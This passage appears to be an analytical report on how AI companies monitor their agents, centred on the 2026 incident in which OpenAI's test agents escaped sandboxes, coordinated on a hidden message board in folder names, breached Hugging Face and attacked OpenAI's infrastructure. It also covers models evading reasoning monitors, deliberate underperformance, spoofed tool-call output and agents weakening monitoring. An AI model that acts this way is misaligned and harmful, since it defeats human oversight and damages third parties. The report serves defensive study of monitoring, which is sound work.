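| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A monitor that reads only the agent's output doesn't receive the task, so it has to rely on what the agent repeats about it. About half the text from agent programs eventually reaches a monitor that also reads prompts. A further stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 sessions a week for researchers to read.

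Most of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a real-time classifier for internal cybersecurity tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking suits these tests because a model in a sealed environment has no legitimate need for the internet. Blocking a support agent's emails would cause more disruption.

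Anthropic also found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. Those flags concerned faulty training environments rather than agent sessions, but reviewers of sessions could make the same mistake. A company that counts every dismissed flag as a false positive may underestimate its monitor's precision.

### When the written reasoning reveals less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra launched on 3 September, said that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

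The system card compares a monitor that reads only the reasoning, one that reads only the actions, and one that reads both. All three also get the task. The score combines recall *R* with the false positive rate *F*:

score = *R* (1 − *F*).

A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would score 0.81, while one that flagged everything would score 0.

The monitor that read only reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, and the monitor that read everything also tended to score lower. The action-only monitor scored higher on Astra, partly because Astra hid stolen figures less skilfully than Sol in one test. Access to the reasoning still helped a great deal overall. The lower scores were mainly due to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When it wrote more, most of the gap disappeared, except in two tests where its reasoning still omitted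 or disguised what had influenced it.

In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target. The reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also had access to the actions caught them all.

It is therefore risky for a monitor to rely mainly on an agent's reasoning, and tool calls become more important as evidence. An agent that leaves its motive out of its reasoning still has to make a call to send an email through a tool. Calls are much less useful when the harm comes from the agent doing its work badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on coding tasks, the first stage of OpenAI's working monitor caught less than half of the deliberate failures, even though it read the full session.

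The reasons for the change are still unclear, but OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's design didn't cause its greater control over its reasoning. Some outside experts worry more about later models. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), they fear that other companies will extend looped transformers, the technique behind Astra, until people can no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

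Training can also damage this evidence. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide its intent. OpenAI researchers also co-wrote a paper that year that called this form of monitoring "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. A monitor built around reasoning could lose much of its value when the provider updates the model.

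Customers have less access to the reasoning than OpenAI does, because OpenAI doesn't expose the full text through its public interfaces. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The insurance company would have to rely mostly on calls and its own records. OpenAI's monitor has the reasoning, but it has the company's list of authorised accountants only if the agent looks it up.

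### Delay and computing costs

OpenAI's monitor for Astra customers runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a session when it detects a serious problem. According to the system card, harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. A pause may protect most of a coding job that runs for hours, but the support agent could send Dana the email within seconds. To prevent that, the company would have to hold risky calls, such as payments and emails to unfamiliar addresses, until they are checked.

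Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to its Chat Completions interface. Some requests through its newer interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor checks each one separately and can't group them into a session or pause that session. The customer therefore needs an interface that links the requests in a session, for the same reason that it needs to link its MCP calls.

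OpenAI estimates that monitoring its training runs and evaluations takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The cost depends partly on how often a judging model rereads the session. If each of *n* calls adds *c* words, a model that rereads everything after every call processes

*c* + 2*c* + ... + *nc* = *cn*(*n* + 1)/2

words, compared with *cn* for a single reading at the end. For a session of 100 calls, that is about 50 times as many. Storing earlier calculations can reduce the cost, and so can checking less often, but longer gaps give an attacker more time.

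### Private data and hostile text

A monitor needs the ticket, Ms Reed's record and the email to judge the 02:14 session. If the company uses an outside monitoring service, her data goes to another business. If the company also stores sessions for analysts, more of its employees can read them.

Keeping less data makes alarms harder to check. According to the system card, OpenAI honors its Zero Data Retention commitments not to store certain customers' data, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. A customer without its own log may not be able to tell whether the alarm was correct.

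The insurance company could keep flagged sessions and a small random sample for a few weeks, and delete the content of the rest sooner. The sample would help it find attacks the monitor missed. The company could also mask names and passwords before analysts read the sessions, but it should first compare the email's recipient with its records, because masking the address would remove the most important evidence.

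The judging model also reads text that an attacker may have written. A thief's ticket could claim that Ms Reed has authorised Dana, in words aimed at both the monitor and the agent. AgentSight's judging model has the same weakness. A judge without tools can't send the email, but it can wrongly approve it. The agent's account of its work can also mislead the judge. In one OpenAI test, a monitor that read the full session accepted Astra's claim that sabotage was a permitted test.

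It is safer to ask the judge narrow questions and check the facts with ordinary software. The judge could decide whether the email contains customer data, while the software looks up the recipient in the list of representatives. The agent should also have no access to the monitor's settings. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents on two internal coding tasks had weakened its monitoring.

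### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence on these monitors comes from the companies that run them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't assess the monitors' overall effectiveness from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. According to the paper, no other company was known to have published anything about monitoring its own agents this way, which leaves out Google and Microsoft.

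According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a filter passes 80% of those to reviewers and the reviewers recognise 90% of what they see, the whole system catches only 65%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every session that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI recommends that companies also publish the share of traffic they monitor and the delay before they detect an attack.

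UK AISI tested Astra, and its results in OpenAI's system card support the warning about written reasoning. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. But UK AISI didn't test whether Astra could evade a monitor, and it couldn't complete its monitoring tests on agents.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra. It warns that this is weak evidence, because Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting.

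METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, came closer to testing the monitors themselves. In early 2026 it found gaps in coverage and serious weaknesses, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary. This was before the expansions that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August.

Researchers can also compare judging models without access to a company's internal systems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used such models to search 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring. Some of the sessions come from the public dataset SWE-chat, so other researchers could run their own judges on these and have people review the sessions where the verdicts differ.

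## Incident reports and which tools raised the alarm

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have each published an account of the breach, and together these show which tools raised an alarm, who received it and what those people decided. Two weeks before the breach, a conventional security tool at OpenAI flagged what the agents were doing, and staff let the evaluation continue.

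### From the first notes to the breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, an internal server that stores software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents turned that server into a message board and a route to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, of which about 700 joined the attack.

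| Stage | Where the activity showed | Alert | Who saw it and what they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May: agents in training runs leave each other notes and reach the internet | Files in Artifactory, requests through a web cache | None reported | An OpenAI team noticed both around 26 May. OpenAI doesn't report a decision. |
| 26–27 June: agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | Scanning inside the research network | Security monitoring tool, 27 June | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop. |
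| 4–5 July: heavy use by agents brings Artifactory down | The outage, then unknown accounts and plugins | Monitoring alert, 5 July | Responders took the server offline, closed the known holes and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
| 8–10 July: agents reach the internet again and organise | Folder names in Artifactory, the agents' written reasoning | None reported | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports. |
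| 11–13 July: agents work inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security records | Hugging Face's anomaly detection, time unpublished | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. |
| 19 July: agents take over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Calls to identity services | Security monitoring tool, 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. |

OpenAI is the only source for the entries on its alerts. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that he and the METR researchers agreed to study the agents' behaviour and not the safeguards, and that they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out.

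The two stages without an alert left plenty of evidence. From 8 July the agents wrote their messages as folder names. They could do this with the permission they needed to install packages, so a check on each request would have passed every one. But by 20 July the part of Artifactory that served as the main board held about 20 million files and folders, 1.2 million of them messages or pieces of files. METR estimates from a first inspection that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. A count of new folders per agent might have raised an alarm without any analysis of what the names meant.

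The agents also described what they were doing openly in their reasoning. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. A monitor reading that text would easily have detected the behavior, but OpenAI's session monitors weren't running on these evaluations.

### The alert of 27 June

The alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries the same entry point on many machines to find out which ones respond. The agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory at 20:15 UTC the evening before, so the tool raised the alert at most about 28 hours later. Responders linked the sweep to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised against stopping the run.

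The detection mostly worked. A conventional tool flagged an agent's suspicious scanning, and the people who investigated found the right evaluation and server. But the tool did not flag the stolen administrator access. OpenAI reports that responders found the unauthorised account only on 5 July, after the outage.

The failure of interpretation is harder to judge. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so responders may have expected traffic that looks like hacking. But the task was to exploit one assigned target, which didn't call for scanning other machines or exchanging notes with other agents. The responders knew the agents had done both, but seem to have misjudged how serious it was. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board on 5 and 6 July, more than a week after on-call staff had identified it.

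The response was the clearest failure. Staff could have paused one test run with little disruption while they found out how its agents had got onto the network. OpenAI is now addressing this failure by writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may stop the work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also presents the June decision as a failure to act on a warning.

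OpenAI hasn't published how many times the same rule had fired on earlier evaluations, and that number could change this verdict. Letting the run continue would look like a normal, if unlucky, decision if the rule had fired on a hundred earlier evaluations and every alert had been harmless, but careless if it had fired only twice.

Stopping the run might not have prevented the breach, either. OpenAI took the whole server offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt one online early on 6 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents regained internet access through a different route. By then, the model that did most of the damage had already been trained while the first message board existed. A pause in June would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask why agents were talking to each other. May may have been a better time to intervene, when the OpenAI team first noticed the notes and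 the forbidden internet access.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' prompts, reasoning or tool calls. Its staff were dealing with an outside intruder and had only their own records to work with. The insurance company would be in the same position if someone else's agent attacked it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a pipeline in which a language model sorts through the records and warnings from the company's security tools with detecting the intrusion. Hugging Face recognised the intrusion by linking several warnings, none of which identified it alone. Because the pipeline used a language model to judge events on Hugging Face's machines, rather than the calls of a known agent, it was neither a traditional tool working alone nor a call-sequence monitor.

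The agents were easier to detect because they stole credentials, took control of servers and moved from one cluster of machines to the next, all actions that conventional tools are built to record. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy were new. Conventional tools would have had much less evidence to record in the case of the email to Dana.

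Even here, some of the traffic looked ordinary. The agents controlled the servers they had taken over through a script that fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds. A network log would show this as Hugging Face's servers connecting to Hugging Face's own site. A rule that flags strange destinations would probably have missed it, but one that flags connections at regular intervals might have caught it.

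The alarm most likely came on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and METR cites it as having cut off access on the 13th. The agents had been stealing data since early Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". That wording suggests that a warning may have gone unanswered over the weekend, but Hugging Face hasn't confirmed this. It also hasn't published which warnings the pipeline linked, or how often the pipeline links harmless ones.

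### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

Hugging Face's public disclosure didn't lead OpenAI to suspect its own models. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led to the answer came two days later, when OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual calls by Artifactory's accounts to identity services, which issue and check credentials. The useful signal did come from API calls, but the infrastructure had logged them; they didn't come from a record of the agent's session. The flagged calls came from the agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems by then, not from the attack on Hugging Face.

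The alert came at 12:03 UTC, well before most of that day's damage. At 14:43 the agents were stealing access tokens, which led them to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying server. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI doesn't explain the delay, so it's unclear whether the alert sat in a queue or the investigation took that long.

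On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Neither company's records had been enough on their own to identify the attacker, but the two sets matched.

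### Reconstructing about 17,600 actions

Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack step by step. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its account, which groups about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July into about 6,280 clusters. The record of these actions came mainly from logs on the agents' base, a code sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

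These logs covered more than Hugging Face could have recorded itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

| Date | Reconstructed actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the sandbox, setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through Hugging Face's clusters |
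| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, cleaning up |

The agents took about 28% of the actions in the first two days, before they had got any data out of Hugging Face's servers. The total also doesn't measure the damage, because most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), and the agents often told the cloud systems to simulate a destructive step instead of carrying it out.

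Hugging Face had language models read the log and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A company that plans to analyse incidents this way should test its chosen model on real attack logs beforehand.

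Hugging Face doesn't report how accurate the reconstruction is, but METR's experience suggests some caution. Its team had GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 very long transcripts, using roughly $400,000 of free credits in six days. In one early draft, the model overlooked a large amount of data. The researchers didn't notice for some time, and METR expects that errors remain.

The transcripts were also not fully reliable. Some agents found a way to make a tool call appear to run one command while another ran. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or more than 7%. All of them looked like small, obvious tests, and the steps to set up the trick were still visible. But a monitor that relies on the reported calls would have evaluated commands that never ran, while a sensor on the host machine might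 have recorded the real ones.

OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that nobody edited the logs afterwards, since a log can accurately record a false result. A false result is a problem for a monitor whether or not anyone edited the log.

### Whether OpenAI's production guardrails would have caught it

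OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for these evaluations to measure what the models could do. It claims in its report that the safeguards it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The claim covers several systems, and the evidence for them varies.

One is a set of classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the models' answers on high-risk ExploitGym tasks. This is believable, and METR, which didn't assess the question, also thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions. But ExploitGym tasks require working exploits, so the classifiers would also flag an agent doing exactly what OpenAI had asked. Their flags wouldn't distinguish the authorised test from the break-in. A company that uses agents to test its own defences would have the same problem.

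OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. With these in place, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. This would be valuable for prevention, but it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the remaining attacks.

The most relevant test used auto-review, a Codex feature in which another model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. OpenAI applied it to recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested, how it chose them, or who decided which actions were dangerous. It also gives no results for harmless runs, so a reviewer that objected to every request would also pass this test.

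"Most" means different things for an alarm and for a barrier. Suppose auto-review catches 90% of dangerous calls, and that its mistakes are independent. If an agent makes 20 dangerous attempts, it is virtually certain that at least one will be flagged, so auto-review would work well as an alarm. As a barrier it would do badly, because the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

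The reviewer's mistakes probably wouldn't be independent in practice, since a call that gets past the reviewer once may do so again. These agents kept trying for days and shared whatever worked. A replay can't show how they would have adapted to repeated refusals.

OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitors it has deployed since the incident would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, since agents wrote freely about cheating and were on the internet three days before they got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI describes no test behind the claim and acknowledges that hindsight has improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. A page also depends on people to act on it, and on 27 June people received one and decided to carry on. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out an urgent alert or pausing the work addresses that weakness more directly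 than a better monitor would.

Security vendors have made similar claims. Elastic matched its existing endpoint and cloud rules to each stage of the attack and replayed the intrusion through its own alert-sorting model, using mock data. It doesn't claim complete coverage. The exercise shows that rules exist for many of the agents' actions, such as reading stored secrets, but not whether those rules would have fired on Hugging Face's machines or how many harmless alerts would have surrounded them.

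A fairer test would fix a monitor's settings before running it on all of OpenAI's evaluations from May to July, including the harmless ones. Reviewers who didn't know which runs belonged to the incident would judge the alerts. OpenAI has the data for this test, which would measure both recall and the false positive rate.

### Time from event to discovery

Discovery and public disclosure are easy to confuse because outsiders often learn only the date of disclosure. The table lists the two separately for the events around the breach.

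| Event | Began | Discovered | Delay | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in training runs | 12 May | Around 26 May, by an OpenAI team | About 2 weeks | 5 August |
| Administrator access to Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July (scanning flagged on 27 June) | 9 days | By 26 August |
| Breach of Hugging Face, discovered by the victim | 11 July | Probably 13 July, exact time unpublished | Up to about 2½ days | 16 July |
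| The same breach, traced by OpenAI to its agents | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 21 July |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure | 9 July | 19 July | 10 days | 5 August |

Hugging Face noticed the breach about a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, although OpenAI had the agents' complete reasoning and Hugging Face had none of it. This is weak evidence about which kind of record is better, because OpenAI had no monitor running on its richer record. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, fairly concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate, but part of the failure was a lack of coverage.

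Some OpenAI staff knew about the message board in May, ten weeks before the company described it publicly at the Black Hat security conference in August. Someone who had only the August disclosure date might wrongly conclude that nobody had noticed the board for months.

According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. If the earliest breach happened in April, at least three months passed before the public learned of it, but it is unclear how long Anthropic took to notice. Axios adds that Meta has reported a model hacking real systems during testing, but doesn't say when this happened or when it was discovered. Neither case can be ranked against the Hugging Face breach until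 the discovery dates are known.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

Every case in the table became known because something went visibly wrong or somebody looked. Artifactory crashed, Hugging Face had a working detection system, and the agents went on to attack OpenAI itself. An attack by a quieter agent, or on a victim without a security team, might never have been reported. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent noisy attacks, which network and endpoint tools are best able to detect.

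OpenAI's investigation uncovered some earlier activity that had been missed. It found that agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. It also found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used Hugging Face tokens that their owners had accidentally made public, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform to reach the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. Without that breach, perhaps nobody would have looked for the earlier activity. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, which would make their discovery depend less on luck.

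Incident reports also leave out alerts that uncovered no incident. Port sweeps and unusual identity calls preceded serious discoveries here, but a busy research network may produce both every day. In Sophos's data on coding agents, harmless work set off rules meant to detect intruders. To learn how useful an alert is, a company has to record the outcome of every alert, including those its staff dismiss, and re-examine a sample of the dismissals. With that practice, someone might have re-examined the port sweep of 27 June and taken it seriously before 11 July.
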